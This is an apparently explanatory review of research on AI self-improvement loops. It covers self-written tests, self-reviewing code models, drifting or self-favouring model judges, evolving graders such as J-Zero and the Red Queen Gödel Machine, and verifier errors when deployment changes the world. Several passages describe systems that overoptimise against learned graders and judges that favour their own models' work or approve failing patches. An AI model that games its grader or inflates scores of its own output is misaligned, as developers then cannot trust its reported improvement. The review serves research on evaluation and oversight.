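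The self-score was much better at showing the direction of change. Both scores moved in 11 of the 24 steps, in the same direction in ten of them. In six other steps, the self-score rose but the held-out score did not change. A developer could therefore have used the self-score to choose between versions with little risk of making the agent worse, but not to estimate how good the agent was. These figures exclude the builds that saturated immediately, where the self-score gave no direction.

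It is also unclear whether optimising against a self-written evaluation helped. For three models, the researchers compared builds with and without this step and found no detectable effect on the held-out score. With only three builds per task in each condition, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. For Opus 5 in Anthropic's own coding tool, the estimated gain was 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 10.1.

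### Why self-written tests work better in some loops

Self-scores gave almost no guidance in the Atari experiment but some in AppSci-Bench, and the two set-ups differ in several ways that could explain this. The 35 Atari programs came from runs with no gate, whereas the builders in AppSci-Bench kept a new version only if its self-score rose. The Atari agents could also rewrite their tests in every round, so a score from round nine might not measure the same thing as one from round eight.

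The Atari agents also had to learn by trial and error what good play involved, while a builder in AppSci-Bench could ask the client what the job required. The final games behaved differently from the Atari agents' own tests. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so they cannot show which mattered most.

A Microsoft study suggests that writing the tests once and making them strict helps. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a few criteria for judging its own work on customer-service and app-based tasks, using only public documents such as a company's rules. After each attempt, the same model applied these fixed criteria to the records the attempt left behind, such as a changed booking, and to the agent's account of what it had done. If the attempt failed, the agent tried once more, and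 the second attempt replaced the first only if it passed or scored clearly higher.

The method raised the success rate by 6.0 points over the plain agent, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +12.3. In a separate set of runs, it raised the rate by 7.8 points, and removing the second attempt lowered it by the same amount, so the retry accounts for about all of that gain. The method also used more computation than the plain agent.

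The self-written criteria were inaccurate. On the airline tasks, they passed only 6% of the work, although about two-thirds of it was correct. Across the sets of tasks that Asgari and colleagues examined, the criteria wrongly failed dozens or hundreds of attempts per set but wrongly passed at most ten. The information limit restricts the sum of the two error rates, so a designer can accept a high rate of one error to keep the other low. Here a false failure led only to a second attempt, while a false pass would have let a wrong answer through.

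The same strictness would do more harm in the Atari loop, where rejecting a good edit means losing an improvement. A gate that rejected almost every edit would leave the agent with its weak starting program.

Freezing the criteria had no obvious drawback. When Asgari and colleagues let the model keep revising them during use, it did no better than with a fixed set first calibrated on ten tasks with known results. But freezing the criteria can't correct a model's poor judgement. In a single run with Claude Opus 4.8 on telephone-support tasks, correct attempts scored no higher on the criteria than incorrect ones, although always choosing the better attempt would have raised the success rate by 18 points.

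Comparing machine-written tests with an outside verdict can also improve them. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for generating tests. On all four benchmarks where running the work decides the result, its tests agreed with official verdicts more often than tests from seven other systems did.

### Models that review their own code

So far the models' weights have stayed fixed, and self-written tests have decided only which program or answer to keep. When a model also trains on the code it approves, its judgement can change along with its writing. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, give a simple proof of what happens if a reviewer stops discriminating. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c for some task, and r(c) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

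q(c) = p(c)r(c)/Z,

where Z is the overall share that the reviewer accepts. If the reviewer gives every program the model is likely to write the same chance of acceptance, κ, then Z is also κ. The two cancel, and q(c) = p(c). Training on the approved code is then the same as training on everything the model writes, whether the reviewer accepts 10% of it or all of it.

The experiments are less clear-cut than the theorem. Four small code models trained on their own output for five rounds, with 5,000 programs selected in each round. Some runs had no review. Others used fixed external checks, which accepted code if it compiled or if it was long enough and not too repetitive. In the self-review runs, the model kept the quarter of its programs that were most predictable to it, or the quarter it was most likely to label "good" rather than "bad".

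The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, before training and after the fifth round. For each kind of review, it shows the better of the two methods.

| Model | Before | No review | External check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
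| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse under every kind of review. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs external verification, but self-review gave the best result for three of the four models. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On MBPP+, another set of basic problems, StarCoder2 did best with no review.

The external checks were probably too weak to test external review fairly. Code can compile and still give wrong answers. For the Qwen model in the fifth round, the compilation check raised the share of runnable training programs from 33% to 90%, but the model still lost about three-quarters of its original HumanEval+ score.

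In another test, the researchers added 5% fresh, verified code to each round. The model kept only 18% of its original score, compared with 25% when they used the same filter without fresh code. This result fits poorly with the calculations in which even a small share of outside data limits the damage, but one short experiment with such erratic results is weak evidence against them.

The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that a loop's acceptance scores can rise while correctness falls. The published figures support this only in part. When SantaCoder selected its most predictable programs, its recorded pass rate rose from 17% to 24% over five rounds, while its MBPP+ score fell from 14% to 3%. StarCoder2's pass rate ended about where it started, although its MBPP+ score halved. The "good or bad"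 method always kept exactly a quarter of the programs, so its pass rate could not have risen.

Song and colleagues also work out when an AI reviewer can safely replace an external one. Suppose the two reviewers' chances of accepting any given program never differ by more than ε, and the external reviewer would accept at least a share z₀ of what the model writes. The share of the training data that changes when the AI reviewer takes over is then at most

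ε/(z₀ − ε).

With ε = 0.05 and half the code acceptable, the bound is about 11%. If the model gets worse until only 10% of its code is acceptable, the bound rises to 100% and guarantees nothing, even though the AI reviewer is as accurate as before.

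## Graders that change along with the system they grade

A grader can also stop being useful because the work it grades gets better. Suppose it catches arithmetic slips in proofs but misses gaps in the argument. While the system still makes slips, the grader's marks help it improve. Once the slips are gone, every proof gets full marks, including those with gaps, so the marks no longer help the system improve.

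Training against a frozen grader beyond that point can do harm. Chen and colleagues highlight a 2023 result by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that true quality peaks and then falls if a system optimises hard enough against a learned grader.

Retraining the grader can raise its ceiling, but marks from before and after the change are no longer comparable. The grader may also pick up the system's mistakes. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that revising a grader on outputs it selected earlier may reinforce its blind spots. In the example, the grader would have passed proofs with gaps, and retraining on them might teach it that gaps are acceptable.

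### Model judges and their preference for their own text

Many of these graders are model judges, language models that score or compare answers. The approach became popular in 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time. According to Chen and colleagues, Zheng's team also found that the judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers.

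Model judges' preference for their own text has received the most study. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that this preference is correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own writing, and that it persists even when the judge's own answer is worse.

A judge's bias toward its own text is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, the judge may prefer that text because it really is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses other models as reference judges to account for this. If a judge prefers its own answers in 60% of comparisons and the reference judges prefer the same answers in 52%, only the difference of eight percentage points counts as bias. But this method would miss a preference that all the models share.

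A recent measurement by Iacob and colleagues has the same difficulty. Their search produced an AI reviewer that had learned from real accept-or-reject decisions on scientific papers. In a test, it accepted 45% of human-written papers but between 64% and 86% of the papers from three AI writers. The reviewer and the writers ran on the same model, GPT-5.5. No human experts read the AI papers, so nobody knows how many deserved to be accepted. Still, real reviewers had accepted only half of the human-written papers, and it seems unlikely that papers an AI wrote from a title and an abstract were so much better.

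### When the rise comes from the judge

A constant bias in a grader can mislead a developer about how good a system is. Evaluator drift, a change in scores caused by a change in the grader rather than the system, can also mislead them about whether the system has improved. A developer who has replaced both the system and the grader can score each system with each grader to help separate the two effects.

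| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 60 | 66 |
| New judge | 70 | 74 |

The published score would rise 14 points, from 60 to 74. But the new system scores only 6 points higher than the old one under the old judge, and 4 points higher under the new judge, so at most 6 of the 14 points come from the change in system. If the system was trained against the old judge, 4 points is probably the better estimate, because the other 2 may come from overfitting to that judge.

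To fill in the table, the developer has to save the old system's answers and score them again with the new judge. Doing this for every saved version makes the scores comparable, because they all come from one judge. Rescoring does not remove errors that the judges share, so the scores may still be wrong. If the new system writes longer answers but not better ones, and both judges favour length, all four numbers could be the same as if the answers had improved.

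A grader can drift even when the developer does nothing. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, used a Gemini model to label answers and had it label 150 of them again a day later. Of the 75 answers it had first labelled "endorse", it gave 24 a different label. A Claude judge made the same decision both times about whether to use the "endorse" label for 95% of the answers. The researchers then locked the Gemini version and rescored the affected comparisons in a single session.

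### Why a conversion formula is often not enough

Rescoring everything costs money, so a developer might prefer to convert old scores into new ones, as one converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether this works by having older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals.

The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Most of this was a general shift, and a formula fitted to 40 or more rescored proposals typically removed about three-quarters of the average difference, but it accounted for little of the variation between proposals.

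The formula failed with Gemma. The newer version was stricter than the old one on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43. It also ranked many proposals in a different order. If the old version gives two proposals a 6 and the newer version gives one a 5 and the other a 7, no formula can convert the 6 into both.

The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made its scores almost useless. Reading its comments would not have revealed the problem, because they were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Zhang and Yang recommend withholding such a judge altogether.

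If a developer had used these judges to pick the best 30% of proposals, switching versions would have changed 37% of the picks with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Some of this is noise, since the same judge also changes its picks when it scores the proposals twice. The new versions added 12 percentage points to that noise with Qwen, 35 with Gemma and 14 with Mistral.

Newer judges aren't consistently stricter either. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but the newer Qwen judge was more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar inconsistency in essay marking. Agreement with human markers changed clearly in four of five version updates, and two successive updates to Claude Sonnet moved it in opposite directions.

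### Detecting a changed judge with human labels

Scoring with both judges requires access to the old one, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) notes that providers may retire or update models without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a check that needs only the current judge. The judge keeps rescoring a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. The product being evaluated can't affect those answers, so if the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks changes, the judge must have changed.

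Li's test works like a series of bets that the gap has moved. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the stake ever grows to 100 times its original size is at most 1%. There are ten such series, one for each direction of change in each of five marking criteria. If an alarm is raised when any of them reaches 100 times its original stake, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the developer keeps watching. A common alternative, running an ordinary 5% significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each new test is another chance to be wrong.

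In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised most marks by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labelled answers and one rescoring for every five new answers, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 labelled answers and a quarter as many rescorings, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

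An alarm shows only that the judge's marks have changed, and the new marks may be closer to the human ones. The human marks must also remain valid, so someone has to mark the set again if people's standards change.

### J-Zero, where the judge learns alongside the system

Training a judge on its own rankings would reinforce its biases, so a developer who wants to improve it needs other training data. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it.

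The loop runs in rounds of three stages and uses three models: a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them, and a judge that scores the answers from 0 to 1.

1. The challenger learns to write tasks that the solver does badly on. Its reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, less a penalty for tasks that resemble one another. If the average is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.1, the reward is 0.6.
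2. The solver trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, with the judge's score as its reward. This filter helps to remove impossible tasks, since every answer to them should score badly.
3. The judge trains on pairs of answers to a separate set of tasks.

For half the pairs, the solver and the challenger both answer a task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has trained to answer well. For the other half, the challenger splits a task into three to five simpler parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the solver writes in a single attempt. These pairs are meant to show the judge better work than the solver can yet produce directly.

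The judge's own scores play no part in these labels. Its loss on a pair is

−log σ(J⁺ − J⁻),

where J⁺ and J⁻ are its raw scores for the answers labelled better and worse, and σ turns the difference into a probability. If the answer labelled better scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

The labels are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge which answer in each pair was better. In the first round, its choices matched 88% of the labels that favoured the solver over the challenger, but only 21% of those that favoured the combined answer. With equal numbers of each, about 55% of the labels were right, barely better than chance. As training continued, agreement with the solver labels fell to about 66%, because the tasks became hard for both models. Agreement with the combined-answer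 labels rose above 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

The table shows average benchmark scores for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The first column covers mathematics, reasoning and following precise instructions, tasks whose answers can be checked. The second covers open-ended writing and advice.

| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
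| Trained with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Trained with an evolving judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With the evolving judge, scores rose in all ten rounds, by 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 11.2 on open-ended ones. With the frozen judge, they rose at nearly the same rate for three rounds and then levelled off, as they would if they had hit a ceiling. Two earlier methods, one of which relies on majority votes, peaked after two rounds.

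Even so, the frozen judge produced about four-fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths of the gain on open-ended ones. With a smaller judge, letting it evolve added only 0.6 points on checkable tasks. When Chu and colleagues repeated the full method on a small Llama model, the total gain over the untrained model was 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

The judge's score on RM-Bench, an outside test of graders, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Most of the gain came on pairs where the better answer was written more plainly than the worse one, so the judge had become less easily misled by polished writing. This is good evidence that it hadn't simply adopted the solver's habits.

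The loop depends on outside data more than the "zero data" in the paper's full title suggests. The judge began as an existing grader already trained on collected preferences. Chu and colleagues also stopped training when benchmark scores began to fall, so they used outside tests to choose which version to report. Other model judges scored the open-ended benchmarks, which makes the 11.2-point gain less certain than the 9.5-point one.

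### The Red Queen Gödel Machine, where outside labels choose the grader

J-Zero updates its judge every round and has no step that rejects a worse one, whereas Iacob and colleagues built such a step into their system. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. The Red Queen hypothesis in biology holds that species have to keep evolving because their competitors do.

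The system searches through versions of an AI agent's code and prompts without changing the weights of the underlying model. Each version contains agents that do the work, graders that assess it, and another agent that edits all of them.

The search runs in epochs. Within each epoch, one fixed grader scores all the work. Meanwhile, the search tests candidate graders against external labels, such as real decisions about papers, human marks for proofs, or test results for code patches. At the end of the epoch, a candidate replaces the current grader only if it does better on those labels.

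The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each grader's accuracy, roughly the level it has a 95% chance of exceeding given its results so far. A grader right on eight of ten items gets an estimate of 0.53, while one right on 75 of 100 gets 0.67. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy because it has been tested on more items.

When a new grader takes over, the search erases every score that depended on the old one. Suppose a coding agent has passed 30 of 40 tests, and the old reviewer approved 35 of its 40 patches. The search keeps the test results and the patches but deletes the approvals. The new reviewer can then score the patches if the search returns to that agent. Each interval between grader changes is twice as long as the one before, which keeps the total amount of rescoring below twice the total number of evaluations.

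Without erasure, old scores swamped the new ones. The ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, and replacements eventually stopped.

### What the guarantee covers

Let Q(e) be a grader's true accuracy on the full set of labelled items. The search may have tested each grader on only some of them, so it has an estimate b(e) that is off by at most η. If it picks the grader with the highest estimate, then

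Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

A replacement can therefore lower quality by at most 2η. With η = 0.03, a grader with a true accuracy of 0.80 and an estimate of 0.77 could be replaced by one with a true accuracy of 0.75 and an estimate of 0.78. The loss is 0.05, within the limit of 0.06. If the estimates are exact, η is zero and each replacement is a real improvement on the labelled set.

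As with the hidden audit of the Atari programs, small losses could add up unless the search keeps earlier graders among the candidates.

For papers and for one set of coding tasks, Iacob and colleagues added a second objective to correct leniency towards AI work. Each time a grader was replaced, they collected the outputs it had accepted and rewarded new graders for rejecting them. Because this collection changes, the guarantee is weaker and allows a fall of up to 2η + δ, where δ is the most that any grader's score can change when the collection does.

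The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers from the new system's AI writers. It was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 84% for the best reviewer from the same search. Equal acceptance rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The method also treats every AI paper that the old reviewer accepted as one to reject, even if it deserved to pass.

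### Results with evolving graders

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search whose evaluation stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, the new system's best coding agent passed 23 of 28 unseen tasks (82.1%), while the fixed search's best agent passed 21 (75.0%). With so few tasks, this difference could easily be luck.

The evolving grader may not have caused the benefit either. The search produced its winning coder after three of 11 reviewer replacements. Every reviewer before the final one approved at least 82% of the patches that failed the tests, so their approval gave the search almost no useful information. Edits to code that the coder and reviewer shared made up most of the accepted changes, and the benefit may have come from those.

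A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the new system's best writer and 21.8% of those by the fixed search's writer. The new system's best writer took about five times as much computation to find. But the panel still accepted 38.8% of the papers by another of the new system's writers, which took a similar amount of computation to find as the fixed search's writer.

| Reviewer | Fixed search's writer | New system's best writer |
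|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt from an earlier project | 1% | 5% |
| Published reviewer from another search | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed search | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the new system | 10% | 31% |

All four reviewers preferred the new writer, and its advantage remains when the new system's own reviewer is left out. But their acceptance rates for the same papers ranged from 5% to 86%, so the average of 40.5% is a poor measure of how many are good. All four also ran on the same underlying model as the writers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts.

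On mathematical proofs, leaving out the new system's own grader changed which prover scored higher. With that grader on a panel of three, the system's best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, ahead of a hand-built prover at 4.07. With only the other two graders, the hand-built prover was slightly ahead, 4.08 to 4.03.

A separate experiment kept the same paper reviewer throughout, and the search ended with a writer whose 75 papers the reviewer had all accepted. The reviewer still judged 78% of human-written papers correctly, but it could no longer help the writer improve, a problem that replacing graders can prevent.

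### Where outside labels stop helping

J-Zero can work without labelled data, but its judge isn't guaranteed to improve. The evidence of progress comes from benchmarks outside the loop. The Red Queen system needs labels, but it limits how much worse a grader can get on them. This limit applies to graders and doesn't show that the writers or coders are improving. A paper writer's acceptance rates from different epochs aren't comparable, because different reviewers judged the papers.

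Even for the grader, the bound covers only the labelled items, and a better score on those can mean little for new work. Over the first three replacements of the coding reviewer, the score on labelled patches rose from 0.03 to 0.22, but the reviewers still approved nearly everything the coder wrote. The final reviewer scored highest, at 0.48, and approved only 21% of failing patches, but it also rejected about two-thirds of working patches.

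Using the same labels each time the grader is replaced risks overfitting to chance patterns in them. Iacob and colleagues kept separate items for the final test, which reveals overfitting afterwards but doesn't prevent it during the search. The labels can also be wrong, because real reviewers reject some good papers. A grader that matched their decisions perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

Chen and colleagues describe a further problem, frame lock-in, in which a loop with an honest, stable grader keeps optimizing for a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. Better agreement with the labels can't reveal this, because the labels reflect the old goal.

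The mismatch between old labels and new work is easier to address. In each epoch, people could label a small random sample of the system's latest outputs, and the search could test graders on those as well. Running hidden tests would often be enough to label code, but experts would have to read the papers, an expense that an AI reviewer was supposed to avoid.

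## Measuring improvement when deployment changes the world

Outside labels and hidden tests protect a self-improvement loop from a lenient grader, but the wrong update can still score best if the system's surroundings react to it. Suppose a company tests each new version of its driverless-car software on recordings of real traffic, which the software cannot alter. A version that merges into smaller gaps shortens the average trip by 20 seconds in this test. On the road, other drivers brake when the car cuts in, and the slower traffic reduces the saving to 5 seconds. After a few months, drivers have learned to close the gaps when they see one of these cars, and trips take 10 seconds longer than they did with the old version.

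The test was accurate about the recorded traffic. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing property Improvement Fidelity, the extent to which updates that raise a system's test score also improve its performance in the world that results from using them.

### Improvement in the old world and in the new one

A policy, π, is a rule for acting, such as the car's driving software. The verifier is the cheap test that a loop uses to choose between policies, and J_V(π) is the score it gives. J(π; M) is how well the policy really does in a world M, and M[π] is the world that results when π is in use. If π′ replaces π, the improvement on the verifier and the improvement in use are

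Δ_V = J_V(π′) − J_V(π),

Δ_* = J(π′; M[π′]) − J(π; M[π]).

For the cars, Δ_V is a saving of 20 seconds and Δ_* is a loss of 10 seconds. Wang and colleagues measure improvement at three levels of response to find where such differences come from.

| Level | What responds to the new policy | Change in the average trip |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing; the world stays as it was under the old policy | 20 seconds shorter |
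| Actor | The surroundings, such as drivers who brake | 5 seconds shorter |
| Strategic | Other agents' policies too, such as drivers who learn to close gaps | 10 seconds longer |

The direct level corresponds to decoupled risk and the actor level to performative risk. In the construction by Miller and colleagues, every round of retraining lowers decoupled risk but raises performative risk.

### A verifier that is nearly perfect and always wrong

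Wang and colleagues prove that a verifier can be almost perfectly accurate over all policies and still be wrong about every update a loop proposes. For example, 100 policies might have true values that rise in equal steps from 0 to 1, and a verifier might score them all correctly except that it swaps the values of two neighbours. Its average error is about 0.0002, and the correlation between its ranking and the true one is 0.99999. But if the loop only proposes replacing the better of those two policies with the worse, the verifier scores every proposal as an improvement when it is actually a decline. Adding more policies brings both measures of accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect, but the verifier is still wrong about every proposal.

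Ordinary selection can produce a loop that makes only one proposal. Suppose the verifier swaps the two best policies in its ranking. Once the loop reaches the best policy, only the second best has a higher score, so the loop switches to it.

That switch loses only 0.01, because the proof establishes only the direction of the error, not its size. If the verifier's score for every policy is within ε of the truth, its estimate of an improvement is off by at most 2ε. A low average error doesn't guarantee this. If the score is 0.5 too high for one policy in 1,000 and correct for the rest, the average error is only 0.0005, but a search for high scores will tend to find that policy.

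The proof holds even if deployment doesn't change the world. If deployment does change it, that adds another source of error, probably a larger one for ambitious updates, since a policy that acts very differently from the old one has more scope to change its surroundings. Either kind of error matters only if it changes which option the verifier picks. If the best option beats the next best by more than twice the verifier's largest error on any option, the verifier still picks the best one.

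### How often the response changes the choice

To see how often the choice changes, Wang and colleagues simulated two simplified poker games, Leduc and Kuhn, and Melting Pot, a collection of games for several AI agents. Each supplied 30 decisions in which a loop could adopt one of several candidate updates or keep its current policy. In 51 of the 90 decisions, none of the options that scored best on the verifier also did best in use.

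A separate experiment with Leduc poker varied how long the opponents had to adapt. Of the updates that the verifier scored as improvements, 2.5% made the player worse when opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7% did when they adapted for eight. A developer who checked the player's results immediately after each update would have missed nearly all of these harmful updates.

In all these simulations the other players could adapt to a new policy, so the percentages don't show how common reversals are elsewhere. Adaptation wasn't a problem in the hidden audit of the Atari programs, because the games don't learn from the programs that play them. But an agent that negotiates prices or looks for fraud deals with people who learn from what it does.

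### Deciding which updates to test properly

A realistic test, in which the surroundings respond, would reveal many reversals, but testing every candidate this way is usually too expensive. Wang and colleagues propose a rule called PIVOT-KG for spending a limited budget:

1. Use earlier updates that went through both tests to estimate how far the verifier's score tends to be from the improvement in use, and how uncertain that estimate is.
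2. For each candidate, calculate how much a realistic test would be expected to improve the final choice, per unit of cost.
3. Run the most valuable test. Compare the old and new policies from the same starting point and with the same random events, so that luck affects both alike.
4. Revise the estimates, including those for similar candidates that have not had a test, and repeat until the budget runs out.
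5. Adopt the candidate with the highest estimated improvement, or keep the old policy if no estimate is above zero.

If three candidates have estimated improvements of 5, 4.8 and 1, each uncertain by about 1, testing the third would almost never change which one is chosen. The rule therefore assigns most tests to the other two.

The table compares the rule with testing randomly chosen candidates. Regret is the improvement a loop misses by not choosing the best option, so lower is better. A positive difference favours PIVOT-KG.

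| Simulation | Tests per decision | Regret, random testing | Regret, PIVOT-KG | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Melting Pot, long adaptation | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |
| Melting Pot, short adaptation | 5 | 1.035 | 1.610 | −0.575 (−1.042 to −0.180) |
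| Driving, original version | 1 | 0.049 | 0.072 | −0.023 (−0.044 to −0.001) |
| Driving, redesigned version | 4 | 0.044 | 0.006 | 0.038 (0.030 to 0.047) |

The rule clearly helped in Leduc poker and in the redesigned driving simulation, made almost no difference in Kuhn poker, and did harm in two of the secondary comparisons. The driving result is the strongest, but Wang and colleagues obtained it after two earlier versions of the simulation had given inconclusive results at their main budgets. Results from a second driving simulator, MetaDrive, were also inconclusive.

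Choosing the wrong candidates to test doesn't explain most of the weak results. In 97% of the poker and Melting Pot decisions, the rule tested at least one of the two candidates that mattered most. But by the model's estimate, the noise in a test was on average 14 times the gap between the verifier's two leading candidates. With that much noise, a developer needs longer tests more than a better way to choose them. When tests are informative, a developer can stop early. In one Leduc experiment, a stopping rule used 26% fewer hands of poker without reducing the improvement in any of the 30 decisions.

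### Errors that pass from one round to the next

Noise also affects what a developer can conclude from the completed rounds of a loop. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of a study. Gao and colleagues show that the usual intervals are too narrow when a model influences its own data, because these intervals account for sampling error only in the latest round.

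A model fitted to a finite sample is always slightly wrong. When the developer deploys it, the error shifts the next round's data, so the next model inherits part of the error and adds a new one of its own. Let Vₜ be the variance of the model's parameter after t rounds, Σ the variance that one round of sampling adds, and g the amount by which the retrained parameter changes for each unit of change in the deployed one. With a single parameter and a steady Σ and g, the recursion is

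Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + Σ.

With many parameters, these quantities become matrices, but the same reasoning applies. If g is between −1 and 1, the variance settles at Σ/(1 − g²). For the biased coin, g is 0.2, and a correct interval is only 2% wider than the usual one. If g were 0.9, the correct interval would be 2.3 times as wide as the usual one, and the usual 95% interval would contain the true value only about 61% of the time.

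Gao and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated loan market. The lender sets interest rates from predicted risk, and high rates drive away the safer borrowers, so the predictions change who applies. They also ran a language-model experiment and a simulation based on a real study of schools, in which students with poor predicted results are more likely to get extra support. The table shows how often intervals meant to contain the performatively stable value 95% of the time actually did, in 10,000 repetitions of each setting. "One fit" means the developer trained once and stopped.

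| Setting | Feedback strength | One fit | Retraining, usual interval | Retraining, corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, mild feedback | 0.008 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Loans, strong feedback | 0.572 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| School support | 0.131 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language-model routing | 0.066 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

With strong feedback, the interval from a single fit almost never contained the stable value. The interval was valid for the best fit to the first round's data, which it contained 95% of the time, but retraining would settle on a different model. More data in the first round would have made the problem worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong value.

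The 92.1% figure makes the usual interval look better than it is. Retraining never quite reaches the stable value, so Gao and colleagues widened the intervals for that value to allow for the remaining distance. They also checked how often the unwidened intervals contained the value the loop would have reached by the same round with unlimited data. The usual interval contained it 88.8% of the time, close to the 89% that the formula predicts for g = 0.572, and the corrected interval contained it 94.7% of the time.

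The correction requires estimating g. Hardt's decoding gets the strength of feedback from three consecutive models, but only for a simple linear response. Gao and colleagues use a more general method, in which they deploy slightly altered versions of the model, one for each parameter, and measure how the data change. This is feasible with five parameters but not with billions. Like the original convergence theorem, the guarantees assume a strongly convex loss, so they don't cover training a whole language model.

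### A router that learns from its own choices

The language-model experiment satisfies those assumptions by training only a small router. Gao and colleagues kept the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B fixed and gave the model a fast and a slow answering mode. The questions came from GSM8K and from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. For each question, the router chose a mode five times, partly at random, and the model wrote an answer each time. A fixed formula gave credit for a correct answer and deducted 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) generated. The router then trained to predict the mode that produced the highest-scoring answer.

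The router influences its labels because a mode that supplies more of the five answers has more chances to win. If the router favours the slow mode, slow answers will win more often even if they are no better. This feedback was weak. With g at 0.066, inherited error widens an interval by about 0.2%, so the correction made almost no difference.

At the stable point, the average utility of a single answer was 0.500, compared with 0.483 when the router chose each mode half the time. All the gain came from GSM8K, where utility rose from 0.413 to 0.452, while on CommonsenseQA it stayed at 0.539. Training on the best of five answers may partly explain the lack of gain on CommonsenseQA. The slow mode's advantage there is 0.064 for a single answer but only 0.019 when we compare the best slow answer with the best fast one, so the labels contained little evidence in favour of the slow mode.

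The router could have done much better. It settled on the slow mode for 53% of questions, although slow answers were better on average in both sets and far better on GSM8K, where they scored 0.71 against 0.11. The published averages imply that a router choosing the slow mode 90% of the time, the most its design allows, would have scored about 0.60. A penalty on large parameters in the training loss probably kept the router near an even split. A developer can therefore have a narrow confidence interval around the point where the loop settles even when a much better router is available.

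### Measuring how far a system can steer people

In most applications g is unknown, but an experiment can measure how strongly a system affects its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a platform's performative power as the largest average change in people's outcomes that it could cause by switching to another action from a specified set. For a navigation service, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, performative power is how much the service could change traffic by changing its published forecasts.

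Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for web search without the search companies' help. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that could rearrange search results before they appeared. The extension chose the arrangement at random for each search, so the arrangement caused the differences in clicks. Over five months the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut it by 27 percentage points.

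The result in first place got the most clicks on average in every arrangement the researchers tried. Ranking these results by clicks would therefore confirm a search engine's current order, whatever it was, and the researchers describe all the rankings as close to performatively stable. Randomising the order still gave some evidence of quality, because Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top of the page than other results did there, which suggests that it was more relevant. Ordinary click records from a single ranking would not contain that comparison.

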